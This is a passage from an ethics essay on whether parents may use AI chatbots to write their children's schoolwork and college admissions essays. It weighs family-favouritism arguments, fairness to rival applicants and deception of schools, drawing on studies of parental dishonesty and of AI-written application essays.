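Suppose a seventeen-year-old has written a bad first draft about her summer at a garage. Her mother reads it and asks why she stayed after the owner shouted at her in front of a customer. The girl says she wanted to see whether she could finish the engine. Her mother has never heard this. They talk for two hours, partly about the girl's grandfather, who also fixed cars, and then the girl goes upstairs to start again.

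That evening includes nearly everything on Brighouse and Swift's list. The girl has her mother's full attention and hears something about where she comes from. Her mother learns who her daughter is turning into and helps her think for herself. The new draft will probably be better, and it may help the girl beat an applicant whose parents work nights. Bedtime stories give children an unfair advantage in the same way, and the same reasons excuse both.

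Suppose the mother spends ten minutes describing the garage to a chatbot and emails her daughter the result. The girl gets an essay, perhaps a better one than she would have written, but very little of her mother's attention and no practice in making sense of her own life. Her mother acted out of love, in the sense that she wanted things to go well for her daughter, so the essay has the lesser good that Brighouse and Swift allow to any loving gift. In that respect it resembles the school fees, but the school would at least have educated the girl, while the essay only changes what a stranger believes about her.

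Mother and daughter can share the evening by working on the essay together, with or without AI. They could have much the same conversation if they sat down with an assistant that asked the girl questions about her summer. But if the mother rewrote the essay by hand after her daughter had gone to bed, they would share no more of the evening than if she had used the chatbot.

Parents of younger children can make a better case. The parent who finishes the frog worksheet at half past ten is being kind to a tired child on the spur of the moment, not trying to put her ahead of the other seven-year-olds. This is much closer to the occasional homework help that Brighouse and Swift protect than to the choice of a school. It may even serve the relationship if it leaves time the next evening for a story instead of a row about subtraction. But the family could get all of that by leaving the worksheet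 unfinished, with a note saying that she fell asleep. Copying out the answers in pencil so that the teacher won't notice adds nothing that the child needs from her parents.

A teenager might also take a refusal as a lack of love, particularly if friends' parents have all said yes. Brighouse and Swift have no patience with a child who demands a sports car or a ski trip as a condition of staying on good terms. They have more sympathy for a child who isn't bargaining but has grown up where loving parents give such things. Still, they point out that these gifts get much of their meaning from customs, which vary a good deal, and that parents have plenty of other ways to show love. A parent who refuses to write an essay can show love by reading the draft.

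### Favouring a child and wronging someone else

So far, having a chatbot write the essay looks like a weak case of permissible favouring. It might still be permissible if it involved only favouring.

Two girls are competing for one place in a youth orchestra. One girl's father drives her to the audition and doesn't offer the other a lift. The other girl takes the bus, arrives flustered and plays badly, so his daughter gets the place. He has favoured his daughter, perhaps meanly, but he hasn't wronged anyone. If he had instead told the other girl that the audition had moved to Thursday, he would have wronged her by lying, even though he would love his daughter just as much and the other girl would lose the same place.

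Robert Nozick called limits of this kind side constraints, which hold even when crossing them would serve a good aim. Enough love can outweigh an ordinary consideration, such as the cost of petrol, but a side constraint limits which actions a person may weigh up at all. In an extreme example, O'Brien takes for granted that parents may not physically injure other people to benefit their children, even in a society that gives parents a great deal of freedom.

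A parent who is free to help either their own child or someone else's may choose their own out of love. But if love also cancelled what parents owe to other people, any parent could override anyone else's claims for their child's sake. The father who lied about Thursday could not then complain if another parent, out of love for their own child, lied to his daughter.

An application essay written by someone else is like a third way of winning the place, in which the father sends the panel a recording of a professional violinist under his daughter's name. He misleads the panel, and so does his daughter if she goes along with it. The parent's argument fails however much or little this harms the other candidates, because permission to favour a child doesn't include permission to deceive other people on the child's behalf.

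Brighouse and Swift discuss a similar case, in which a parent in an otherwise just society acquires a large packet of stolen resources. They think it clear that the parent may not use it to give their children more than a fair share at others' expense. Parents may spend their free evenings on their children because that time belongs to them, but an examiner's trust that the work is the pupil's own does not.

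A defender of the parent could answer that few such limits are absolute. Lange describes a view on which close ties sometimes lower the bar for harming other people. On this view, a parent might be permitted to harm a stranger to get their own child a badly needed benefit, though it would be wrong to do the same for a child they didn't know. A mother who scrapes a parked car on purpose while rushing her injured son to hospital is easy to forgive. But a place at a first-choice college over a second choice is seldom a badly needed benefit, and a child can apply for it honestly.

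Parents cannot justify using AI to do a child's work on the ground that getting away with it may bring them closer to the child. Brewer-Davis discusses two pirates, one of whom nursed the other through scurvy and received a hand-whittled peg-leg. Kolodny holds that a relationship built on jointly wronging outsiders gives its members no reason for loyalty. Brewer-Davis suspects that the pirates do have reasons to look after each other, but that they still owe guilt and reparation to the merchants they robbed. On either view, the merchants are entitled to get their cargo back.

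How serious the wrong is depends on what the reader needs to know. A teacher who glances at the frog worksheet misses little information and might well have excused the child from it if asked. The history examiner and the admissions reader have a decision to make, and might decide differently if they knew how the work was produced.

### Whether parents lie for their children

People may find it easier to excuse lying for a child than lying for themselves. Houser, List and colleagues (2015) tested this in *On the Origins of Dishonesty* with 152 parent-child pairs at an early childhood centre and research site in Chicago Heights, Illinois. The children were three to six years old, and 88% of the parents were mothers.

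Each parent tossed two coins, each with a green side and a blue side, while the experimenter was out of the room, and then wrote down the result. Two greens won a prize and any other result won nothing, so an honest parent had a 25% chance of winning. The researchers randomly varied whether the prize was $10 in cash for the parent or a pack of toys worth about $10 for the child, and whether the child watched the toss or waited outside. Nobody could catch an individual parent lying, but a group that reported far more than 25% wins almost certainly contained some liars.

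The final column below estimates the share of losing parents who claimed to have won, assuming that exactly a quarter of each group actually won and that no winner claimed to have lost.

| Where the child was | Prize for | Pairs | Reported wins | Losers who lied (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Child | 38 | 58% | 44% |
| Outside | Parent | 38 | 34% | 12% |
| Watching | Child | 42 | 29% | 5% |
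| Watching | Parent | 34 | 38% | 18% |

Parents who were alone claimed many more wins when the prize was a toy for their child than when it was cash for themselves. If the prize made no difference, a gap that large would turn up only about 4% of the time. When the child watched, claims of winning the toys fell by half. Houser and colleagues suggest that parents find it hard to excuse stealing cash, but can think of cheating for a toy as something parents do for their children. They also suggest that parents want to set an example of honesty when their child is watching.

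The rest of the evidence is weaker. Averaged over both prizes, parents claimed 46% wins alone and 33% with the child watching, a difference that was not statistically significant. The overall difference between prizes for the child and prizes for the parent was smaller still. The researchers also report more claimed wins in front of sons (42%) than daughters (28%), but each group had only about 38 pairs, too few for a reliable comparison. *Dishonesty* (2016), the journal version of the study, reports the same main result, that parents lied most when they were alone and the child stood to gain.

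The stakes were tiny, and only a research budget lost money. A parent who wants a history essay written has more to gain and more people to mislead. Still, parents lied most when they were alone and the child got the benefit, which is very like the situation with the frog worksheet. Having a child in the room restrained parents, but this may work differently with teenagers. A seventeen-year-old has to submit the application and vouch for it, so the parent can't hide the lie from the child and may have to talk the child into it.

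The experiment gives parents a reason to distrust their own judgement when they excuse something by saying "it's for my daughter", but it can't settle what they are allowed to do.

### Unjust schools and rich rivals

The parent's case looks strongest when others already treat the child unfairly. Suppose a school gives eight-year-olds two hours of worksheets a night and keeps in at break anyone who hasn't finished. The parents have complained and got nowhere. If they finish the last page with a chatbot, they get back an hour of play and a bedtime story. An honest note would only get the child kept in at break, so the easy alternative in the frog case isn't available. The teacher may learn a little less about the class, but the school's own rule penalises the child for honesty. Finishing the page seems defensible here, and this is a rare case where the value of family life supports the parents.

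A graded essay is harder to defend. Suppose a teacher habitually marks down pupils from the child's ethnic minority. Brighouse and Swift ask whether parents whose children face this sort of bias, or parents who can't read, may buy private tuition to make up the difference. They tentatively say yes. Such parents only want their child to have the chance that a fair system would have given, and Brighouse and Swift think forbidding even that would take too much from parents and children. Matthew Clayton and David Stevens object that each child who gets this help leaves other disadvantaged children further behind. Brighouse and Swift accept this and still side with the parents, but only on the artificial assumption that nobody else has more urgent needs.

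The arguments for favouring one's own child support tuition, which leaves the child better at history, rather than an essay written by a chatbot. A teacher's bias against the child gives the parents a grievance against that teacher alone, and they can ask someone else to mark the essay. A chatbot's essay would mislead the colleges that later read the transcript, which have done the child no wrong, and it would not help classmates who face the same prejudice.

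A poor family applying to a selective college may face rivals whose parents have paid a consultant thousands of dollars. In fairness, this family has a good claim to more help, and an AI assistant can provide much of it cheaply by asking the questions a good coach would ask and pointing out where a draft is dull. Some colleges' rules allow this. Parents may feel that honesty means losing if the rivals' consultants write the essays outright, but a dishonest essay won't necessarily take a place from one of those rivals. It may take one from another poor student who wrote her own.

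## Harm to competing applicants, and the defence that other families do the same

A college has a fixed number of places, so when an essay written by a parent or a chatbot makes one applicant more likely to get in, the others become less likely to. The parent who arranged this has wronged the other applicants, because the advantage comes from breaking an authorship rule that they are keeping. A student who wrote her own essay and lost her place to one who didn't will probably never find out.

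The argument depends on the admissions essay being part of a competition. Rank in an applicant pool is a positional good, meaning that its value to one person depends on how much of it others have. A girl can move up the pool only if someone else moves down, whereas she can become a better writer without making anyone else a worse one. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the frog worksheet, and it applies to the history essay only where someone compares pupils' grades.

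### Ten thousand applicants for a thousand places

When 10,000 equally strong applicants compete for 1,000 places, each has a 10% chance. If one of them submits an essay that her father got from a chatbot and her chance rises to 12%, the extra two percentage points come from the other 9,999 applicants. Each of them loses about two chances in a million, which is too little to notice. Virginia Tech received a record 57,622 applications for 7,000 places, according to Fortune (2025). In a pool that size, the same gain would take about one chance in three million from each rival.

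If 3,000 families do the same, each raising their child's chance to 12%, their children take 360 places instead of 300, which leaves 640 for the other 7,000 applicants. An honest applicant's chance falls from 10% to about 9.1%, and 60 places that would have gone to honest applicants go to these children.

Holding the figure at 12% is a simplification, because the 3,000 also compete with one another. A more realistic assumption is that a substituted essay always makes an applicant 1.2 times as likely to get in as an honest rival, which gives the following chances.

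| Applicants who substitute | Chance for each of them | Chance for each honest applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| 3,000 | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| 9,999 | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | No one left |

Once everybody does it, everybody is back at 10%.

### Loss or unfairness

The father of the single cheat could say that a rival who loses two chances in a million loses nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit counted this among the common mistakes in moral mathematics, since a tiny chance of harm matters when enough people bear it. Here the rivals' losses add up to the girl's gain. Her father's essay changes the result in two cases out of 100, and in each of those one rival loses a place.

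But the loss to other applicants can't be all that is wrong with the essay. The mother who spent an evening asking her daughter about the garage may also have raised the girl's chance of admission from 10% to 12%, and the other applicants would then have lost just as much. A good English teacher raises the chances of a whole class. If causing that loss were enough to wrong the other applicants, the mother and the teacher would be wronging thousands of strangers by teaching children to write.

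The cases differ in how the applicant got ahead. H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls explained the difference with a principle of fair play. When people hold back under a shared rule and each benefits from the others' restraint, anyone who takes the benefit while breaking the rule treats the rest unfairly. An applicant who writes her own essay gives up an easy advantage on the understanding that her rivals are doing the same. Nozick objected that a group can't place someone under an obligation just by giving them benefits they never asked for. That is a reasonable worry about neighbours who organise a scheme and then demand contributions, but it has little force against an applicant who chose to enter the competition and signed a statement that the work was hers.

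Fair play also explains why submitting the essay is wrong even when it doesn't affect who gets in. If the girl would have got in with her own draft, no rival lost a place, but she still used help that the others had given up. The unfairness is more serious when others lose more by it, so it matters a great deal when 60 people lose places and hardly matters to other applicants on a course that takes everyone who qualifies.

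The complaint that competing applicants are harmed depends on there being a rule that other people follow. If a college has no policy on AI, a family that uses a chatbot to tidy a draft may not be breaking any rule, but the Common Application's declaration still rules out having the chatbot write the whole essay.

### Whether AI text helps applicants get in

The arithmetic so far depends on the assumption that a substituted essay raises a child's chance of admission, which the largest study of the question gives some reason to doubt.

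*The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) analysed 81,663 applications to a highly selective, engineering-focused US university over five admissions rounds, from 2019–20 to 2023–24. The essays answered the Common Application's prompts. OpenAI released ChatGPT only a month before the January 2023 deadline, so the researchers treated the 2023–24 round, with 17,654 applicants in their main analysis, as the first in which applicants could make much use of it.

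Nobody had recorded which applicants used AI, so the researchers estimated AI use from the wording of the essays. They used essays from before ChatGPT as the sample of human writing. To get a sample of AI writing, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer the same prompts as if it were a high school student applying to the university. Their software then compared the words in each new essay with the patterns in both samples and estimated the mixture, from 0 (indistinguishable from the human sample) towards 1 (much like the AI sample). When the researchers tested it on texts with a known mixture, the estimates were close to the correct values.

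The researchers compared applicants who had fee waivers, which go to students with documented financial need, with applicants who didn't. About 40% of each group showed no detectable AI text. The average estimate of AI text was higher for the poorer group (10.2% against 8.0%), and more of the poorer applicants passed the researchers' 13% threshold for high use (22.7% against 18.7%).

Applicants with more AI text tended to have worse results. Among applicants with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds, a richer applicant at the high-use threshold had predicted odds of admission (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) about 11% lower than one with no AI text. For a poorer applicant, the odds were about 22% lower. In that round the university admitted or waitlisted 26.3% of richer applicants and 12.3% of poorer ones. Starting from those rates, the predicted chances fall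 to about 24% and just under 10%. Both drops are between two and two and a half percentage points, but that is a fifth of the poorer applicant's chance and less than a tenth of the richer one's.

The AI text may not have caused any of this. Students who find writing hard, or who started their essays the night before, may rely more on a chatbot and also have weaker applications in ways that grades and test scores don't capture. The researchers did not run an experiment comparing otherwise identical applicants who submitted essays with and without AI text.

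The gap in admission rates between richer and poorer applicants was 10.7 points before the final round and 14.0 points in it. Thacker (2026), in *AI in College Admissions Research*, an article for the essay-review company GradPilot, says this gap widened by 31% after ChatGPT's release. But when Lee and colleagues compared one round with the next, they found that the shift came between 2022 and 2023, before many applicants could have used ChatGPT, with no further change between 2023 and 2024. They think a likelier cause than ChatGPT is that colleges were scaling back the test-optional policies of the pandemic, which had helped poorer applicants. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions also makes it harder to compare these years.

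The researchers also could not tell from the text whether a parent or a seventeen-year-old had asked AI to write it, and an essay that a parent or consultant wrote by hand would count as human. Many applicants in the high-use group may have written most of the essay themselves, since an estimate of 13% corresponds to about 85 words of AI text in a 650-word essay.

Careful imitation would be even harder to detect. If a parent gives the AI three of the child's old essays and deletes "multifaceted" from the result, the new essay should resemble the AI sample less. If such essays succeed, the software may count them as successes for applicants who used no AI. The lower odds therefore apply to essays with recognisable AI text, which may be the clumsier ones.

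Other admissions studies also give parents little reason to expect AI to help an application. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) found that a public policy master's programme admitted applicants with AI-written essays less often than comparable applicants without them. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (Hagemann, 2026) examined 6,000 essays from 2,364 applicants to a US medical school, half of them from before ChatGPT. Signs of AI writing predicted neither a higher nor a lower chance of getting an interview or a place.

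If the essay doesn't work, rivals lose nothing, but the child gains nothing either, so the parent has no benefit to set against the dishonesty. A parent who expects the essay to help has to accept that another applicant will lose out. Averages can't rule out a benefit to a particular child. A seventeen-year-old who would otherwise have sent in three flat paragraphs may well do better with a chatbot's essay.

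### What parents want when other teenagers use AI

Parents can accept that their use of AI may harm other applicants and reply that those applicants' families are doing the same. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly other families' behaviour affects what parents want for their own children. Their two main experiments involved 1,992 parents of children aged 13 to 18. The first included only parents in the United States, and the second also included parents in Britain and Canada.

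Each parent named the most they would pay for a three-month subscription to Claude Pro, worth $60, for their teenager to use for schoolwork. The researchers then drew a sum of money at random. A parent whose figure was higher than that sum would get the subscription, and otherwise they would get the money. This makes it best to answer truthfully. If a parent who values the subscription at $25 says $40 and the draw is $30, they get the subscription but would rather have the $30. One parent in a hundred received a prize. The researchers checked whether parents understood the procedure and dropped about half of those who started because they did not.

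Parents said how much they would pay if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. On average, they would pay $1.83 more for every ten-point rise, or about $11 more at 80% than at 20%, an increase of more than 60%. Asking each parent four similar questions in a row could have caused some of this increase, so the researchers also ran a version in which each parent saw only one percentage. Parents who saw 20% offered $17.98 on average, and those who saw 80% offered $26.02.

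The researchers also had a random half of the parents read a warning about a field experiment in which high school students who had used AI later did nearly 20% worse on a test without it. In the researchers' first experiment, the warning made parents considerably more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills but barely changed how much they would pay. It did make them more likely to say they would prefer a world in which no student could use AI tools (57%, compared with 44% of the other parents).

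The finding that warnings don't reduce demand is the least certain of these. Every parent in the first experiment had also read that AI improves students' writing while they are using it. When the second experiment left this out, the warning cut the average offer by about $4 and weakened parents' response to other teenagers' use by about a third, according to the working paper *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025). A stronger warning in a later experiment also reduced offers. But even the parents who read these warnings offered more when more teenagers used AI.

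To check whether parents had taken other families' use as a sign that the product was good, the researchers told some parents that about 80% of teenagers in their state used AI and others that about 40% did. They chose states where their earlier surveys supported either figure. The parents who heard the higher figure did not rate Claude Pro significantly better and were about as likely as the others to want a ban.

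Parents' own explanations fit social pressure better, though not overwhelmingly. The researchers asked 458 parents why they let their teenager use AI despite wanting a ban. The most common reason, given by a fifth, was that their child might otherwise fall behind. Others said their teenager used AI only outside schoolwork or in limited ways, or that they couldn't control their teenager's use. In a smaller experiment with 200 parents, most said they would be unlikely to let their child use AI if nobody else in the class did.

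These parents all put a price on a subscription, which a teenager can use for practice questions as easily as for essays. Nobody asked them to have an essay written, and buying AI for a teenager isn't cheating. So the experiments can't show how many parents would have AI do their child's work because they think other parents have. They do make the temptation easier to understand, since many of these parents wanted the subscription more as other families took it up, even though they would have preferred a world without it.

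### Two families and one place

Bursztyn and colleagues compare the parents' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both act selfishly than if neither does.

In a version for application essays, two equally good applicants compete for one place. If both write their own essays, each has a 50% chance. If one family substitutes, its child's chance rises to 60% and the other's falls to 40%. If both substitute, each child has a 50% chance again. Substitution also has drawbacks, such as lost practice and the risk of discovery. Suppose each family considers these as bad as a drop of five percentage points in its child's chance. The table subtracts five points from the score of any family that substitutes, and lists the first family's score followed by the second's.

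| | Second family is honest | Second family substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| **First family is honest** | 50, 50 | 40, 55 |
| **First family substitutes** | 55, 40 | 45, 45 |

Each family scores five points more by substituting, whether or not the other does. But if both substitute, they each score 45 instead of the 50 they would each score if neither did.

The dilemma disappears under different numbers, though. A family that puts the loss above ten points does better by staying honest whatever the other family does, and parents who want their child to learn to write might put it that high. There is also no dilemma if admissions readers don't favour substituted essays, because the ten-point gain doesn't exist. Both families are then giving up five points for nothing, and either could stop without putting its child at a disadvantage, though parents can still feel trapped if they believe the essays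 work.

The two-applicant example also exaggerates the effect of a single dishonest rival. In the example, one such rival lowers an honest child's chance of admission by ten percentage points, but among 10,000 applicants, one lowers it by only two in a million. A parent facing a pool of that size must be reacting to what thousands of families seem to be doing.

Even then, by this arithmetic, parents have no extra incentive to join in as others do. In the earlier table, substitution adds 2 percentage points to a child's chance when nobody else does it and 1.7 when everybody else does. The child's chance without it falls from 10% to 8.3%, and parents may mind falling behind more than they value getting ahead. In their formal model, Bursztyn and colleagues make the related assumption that other students' AI use harms students without AI more than students with it. This may be true of classroom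 grades, but it doesn't follow from competition for a fixed number of places.

Many parents in the experiments wanted a ban that did not exist. It isn't unfair to buy a permitted tool while hoping that someone will prohibit it for everybody, just as someone who would vote for higher taxes needn't send the government extra money in the meantime. College applicants' parents are in a different position, because application essays already have the rule that would get families out of the dilemma. A parent who has an essay written for their child breaks that rule while other families follow it.

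### Substituting in self-defence

Some parents may see themselves as retaliating. They could say that they are only protecting their child from the effects of other families' cheating, which came first.

Self-defence can justify harming an attacker, but a parent who substitutes an essay can't choose which applicants it harms. In the pool where 3,000 of the 10,000 applicants have substituted essays, one more family doing so raises its child's chance of admission from 9.4% to 11.3%. The other applicants' chances fall in proportion to what they were, so about a third of the loss falls on applicants who cheated and two-thirds on applicants who wrote their own essays.

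Joining in also gives the child more than she lost to other families' cheating. Her chance of admission would have been 10% if everyone had been honest, and it is now 11.3%. Joining in would bring her back to only 10% if practically everyone else had already done it.

In the extreme case where every rival had also substituted AI's work for their own, the defence does hold against the other applicants, because no honest applicant would be left to overtake. Fairness requires a family to keep a rule only while others are keeping it. Rivals who had all broken the rule could hardly complain, though an admissions reader who still relied on it might.

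Undergraduate admissions don't appear to be anywhere near that point. Isley and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of college applicants said they had used AI to help write their personal essays, and a fifth of those, or about 6% of all applicants, had used it to produce a final draft. Some applicants will not have admitted it, and the practice can spread quickly. More than half of recent applicants to the master's programme submitted at least one essay that was probably mostly AI-written, though a large minority submitted none. Parents may be confusing using AI at all with having it write the essay. More than 90% of the parents in Bursztyn and colleagues' main experiments said their teenager had used AI tools, so it is nearly true that everyone uses AI, but that doesn't show that everyone has their essay written.

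Self-defence also has to be necessary, and families have other ways to narrow the gap. They can ask the child better questions, find a teacher to read the draft, or add colleges to their list that interview applicants or give essays less weight. If they know that a particular applicant's consultant wrote the essay, they can tell the college. Even then, a child who keeps the rule may have a slightly lower chance of admission than one who doesn't, and honest families have a right to resent that sacrifice. But their complaint is against the families who cheated and the colleges that let them, and if they have an essay written too, much of the harm falls on other honest families.

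A parent who sincerely believes that everyone cheats is less to blame than one who knows better. The parent may have heard that everyone does it from a school counsellor, or inferred it from hints by the parents of last year's successful applicants. But whatever the parent believes, the cheating does the same harm to honest applicants.

### Chatbots as the poor family's consultant

Other parents argue that substitution makes admissions more equal, because a chatbot gives every family something like the help that rich families buy from consultants. Rubin of foundry10 told Education Week that admissions had "never been a level playing field", and pointed to SAT tutors, paid coaches and parents who went to college. She said AI complicates this because it is readily available to everyone. Hagemann raises the possibility that AI could similarly help medical school applicants who have less access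 to editors and advisers.

Some of the evidence fits. Lee and colleagues think poorer applicants used more AI partly because they couldn't get other help with their writing, and cite an experiment in which less skilled writers gained most from using AI. The essays of richer and poorer applicants also differed in vocabulary and complexity in 2020, but were much more alike by 2024. This trend began before ChatGPT was released and sped up afterwards.

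Other studies disagree about which families use AI most. Hagemann found no significant link between signs of AI writing and applicants' family background. GradPilot (2026) cites a foundry10 survey of 523 teenagers who had applied to college, in which poorer applicants reported using AI less than better-off ones. GradPilot sells essay reviews, and teenagers may not report their AI use accurately, but Lee and colleagues' estimates come from only one engineering school, so they can't show which families use AI most either.

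At that engineering school, at least, AI text was associated with a larger fall in the odds of admission for poorer applicants, despite their greater use of it. Lee and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Poorer applicants may have less practice in directing a chatbot and may leave more of its wording intact. Admissions readers may also be more suspicious of polished writing when it doesn't seem to match the rest of an application. The poorer applicants' AI-assisted essays were about 3% shorter and used about 4% fewer different words, but all the measured features of style accounted for only about 7% of the difference between the groups. The researchers had no direct evidence of what readers were thinking.

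If suspicion is part of the answer, it also harms honest applicants. A tired reader may suspect that a girl from a poor school who writes beautifully used a chatbot. René Kizilcec, one of Lee's co-authors, told QS Insights that admissions officers are often overconfident about spotting AI and do only slightly better than chance. Every substituted essay that readers notice gives them another reason to doubt the next good one, and counting places leaves out this harm to rivals.

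People also judge a chatbot's help more harshly than a consultant's. GeekWire reports that participants in the foundry10 experiment rated the student with a paid coach as average in competence and the one with ChatGPT as less competent. The participants were members of the public, so admissions staff might react differently. If they react the same way, a child whose family can afford only the chatbot will be judged more harshly when the help is discovered than a richer child who had a consultant.

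A consultant can also tell a family what each college allows. Students without one depend more on their school. According to the College Board, which runs the SAT, public schools with more low-income students are the least likely to have an AI policy. A student there could easily break a rule that a consultant would have pointed out.

The equality argument is strongest when parents use AI for the kind of coaching that colleges allow. It is weaker when they use AI to write whole essays, as some consultants do, because this doesn't stop the consultants, and their clients can afford a chatbot too.

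The equality argument also does nothing for poor students who write their own essays. Of the 5,461 fee-waived applicants in the final round of Lee and colleagues' study, about 2,200 had no detectable AI text in their essays. They had the same disadvantages as the families who might appeal to equality and were competing for the same places. Admissions readers often judge applicants in light of their circumstances, so a poor applicant's closest rivals may be other poor applicants. An AI-written essay could therefore do the most harm to the students the equality argument is meant to help.

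## Deceiving schools and universities

Teachers and admissions readers use schoolwork and essays to find out what a child can do, and they lose that information when a parent has AI do the work. This is true even when students aren't competing with each other. A course may have room for every qualified applicant, and a teacher may never rank the pupils who write a history essay.

Schools and universities can't directly observe how well a pupil builds an argument, so they rely on a signal, something observable, such as an essay, that is informative about that ability. A grade is also a signal, and it reaches universities and employers who never see the work behind it. QCA's *A review of GCSE coursework* (2006) gives an example of what people infer from grades, that a student with an A is more likely to succeed at university than one with a D. Ofqual's *Senior leadership team briefing pack*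 (2026), written for schools by England's current exam regulator, gives the same reason for worrying about AI, that qualifications work because they "signal what a student can actually do".

### What readers learn from a good essay

The economist Michael Spence argued in the 1970s that a signal of ability works only if people who lack the ability find it harder to produce. Good essays used to meet that condition fairly well, because a weak writer needed luck, a lot of time or a skilled helper to produce one. A weak writer can now produce one with a chatbot in about a minute.

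Suppose a reader has 100 essays, half from strong writers and half from weak ones. Working alone, strong writers produce a good essay 80% of the time and weak writers 20% of the time. An essay from a parent or a chatbot is always good.

| Who substitutes | Good essays | Share of good essays that come from strong writers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 80% |
| 15 strong and 15 weak writers | 65 | 66% |
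| 30 weak writers | 74 | 54% |
| Everybody | 100 | 50% |

If no applicants substitute, a reader who sees a good essay can be 80% confident that the applicant writes well. If 30 applicants substitute, split evenly between strong and weak writers, that confidence falls to 66%, and a strong writer who did her own work becomes harder to tell from a weak one. Weak writers have more to gain from substituting. If all 30 are weak writers, the figure falls to 54%, only four points above the 50% the reader could have assumed without reading any essays.

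One family hardly changes these averages, but the reader may be quite wrong about that family's child and put her on a course she can't manage or admit her for a talent she doesn't have.

Schools and universities wouldn't be misled if families told them who did what. In *Letter to Exam Board CEOs from Sir Ian Bauckham March 2026*, Ofqual's chief regulator distinguishes this deception from the loss of learning. Bauckham (2026) objects that AI deprives pupils of the learning that coursework is meant to provide, whether or not they admit to using it. He also objects that when AI use is undisclosed, marks no longer fully reflect the student's own work.

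### A master's programme that banned AI

The best evidence of what happens to such a signal comes from Isley and colleagues' study of 7,462 applications submitted to a public policy master's programme between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote at least five essays, mostly of 250 to 500 words, and signed a statement that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation. From 2023 the statement also ruled out generative AI.

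The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector. They counted an essay as AI-written only if the software classified most of the text as AI-produced with high confidence, which could include a person's draft that a chatbot had rewritten. Among applicants from before ChatGPT, the software flagged an average of 0.8%, presumably all by mistake. In 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, including 39% of domestic applicants and 69% of international ones. The true figures are probably higher, because companies tune detectors to avoid false accusations, which causes them to miss some AI text.

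The researchers also had a language model score each essay on seven qualities, then weighted the scores to match ratings by the programme's own admissions staff. Grammar, style and clarity improved a great deal after ChatGPT's release. Substance, such as evidence of leadership or commitment to public service, improved less, and part of that improvement began before the release. Clean prose therefore became a much less reliable sign of how carefully an applicant writes.

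Five admissions staff rated essays for quality and for how likely they were to be AI-written. The essays came from a set of 100, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. The staff scored an AUC of 0.70 at spotting AI, which means that when one AI-written and one human-written essay were picked at random, they rated the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. One of the five gave nearly every essay the same rating.

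GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays that staff thought were more likely written by AI than by a person. In a pool with fewer AI essays, a larger share of staff suspicions would be mistaken.

The programme didn't use detection software or systematically enforce its ban, yet applicants who submitted AI-written essays were less likely to be admitted. In the 2023 and 2024 rounds, each such essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. Most of that gap reflected other differences between applicants, and the estimate fell to 1.5 points an essay after the researchers adjusted for about 400 characteristics, including grades, test scores and recommendation letters. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.3 AI-written essays on average, so a typical user's chance of admission was about 3.5 points lower. Adjusting for essay quality as well raised the estimate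 to 2.6 points an essay, which suggests that better writing had offset part of the penalty. The researchers can't rule out other differences between applicants that the files didn't record.

The staff ratings point to a likely cause. Readers gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and GPTZero's classification of authorship. The classification itself made no clear difference once they adjusted for suspicion. If suspicion lowers the marks, an honest applicant who happens to sound like a chatbot loses as many marks as one who used it. The effect was small, about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale for each step of suspicion. Readers may also have been reacting to a dullness that the quality scores missed.

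These applicants were adults, and nobody recorded whether their parents had helped. The 56% figure can't be applied to 17-year-olds, who write different essays for different readers. The size of the penalty also depends on how selective a programme is and how much weight it gives to essays. AI writing is probably hard to spot in undergraduate applications too, because admissions readers there work from the same sort of evidence, often with fewer essays. A parent who gives a chatbot the child's old work is trying to make the AI's writing harder to detect.

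A signature was also weak protection at the medical school that Hagemann studied. Applicants had certified that neither another author nor AI wrote their essays, but GPTZero rated 12.3% of the main essays from 2023–24 as more likely than not to involve AI, compared with 2.7% of those from before ChatGPT.

### Who deceives whom

Deceiving someone means deliberately giving them a false belief, which a person can do without saying anything false. A seventeen-year-old who submits a chatbot's essay and certifies that it is her own is lying. If her father got the essay for her so that the college's readers would think she wrote it, he has deceived them too, even though he signed nothing and never contacted the college.

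The details of a request often reveal its purpose. The parent who asked for a history essay good enough for a high mark "but not so good that it looks odd" was thinking about what the teacher would notice. Asking for misplaced apostrophes also suggests an intent to deceive, because a parent who only wanted to show a child what a strong essay looks like would not need them.

Teachers as well as pupils have to confirm that English coursework is the pupil's own, so an honest teacher may vouch to the exam board for an essay that a parent supplied. The board then sends universities a grade that relies on the teacher's confirmation.

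How blame divides between parent and child depends mostly on the child's age and whose idea it was. When a seven-year-old hands in a worksheet her parent filled in, the deception is almost entirely the parent's. A fifteen-year-old knows what it means to declare that work is their own, but may find it hard to refuse a parent who has already produced the essay. A fifteen-year-old who asked for the essay bears more of the blame, though the parent could still have said no.

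In another case, the child doesn't know. After her daughter has gone to bed, a mother opens the girl's application, has a chatbot rewrite the essay, and saves the new version over the old one. In the morning the girl signs the declaration and submits the application. The declaration is false, but she believes it, so she hasn't lied. Her mother has deceived her and used her signature to deceive the college.

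If a parent uses AI to write a daughter's admissions essay without telling her, the college's readers are misled as badly as if she had known. Some colleges withdraw offers over AI-written essays, so she could also lose her place for something she didn't do. Not telling her takes away her chance to refuse, even if the parent means to protect her conscience.

### Whether schools and colleges can complain

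Parents may say that schools expect them to help, and many schools do, though they have often been vague about how much. QCA's 2005 review found that teachers and parents gave widely varying help with coursework because they had little guidance on the limits, and QCA promised to write some. A teacher who assumes that parents check spelling isn't misled when they do, and neither is one who sets a papier-mâché volcano knowing that parents build most of them.

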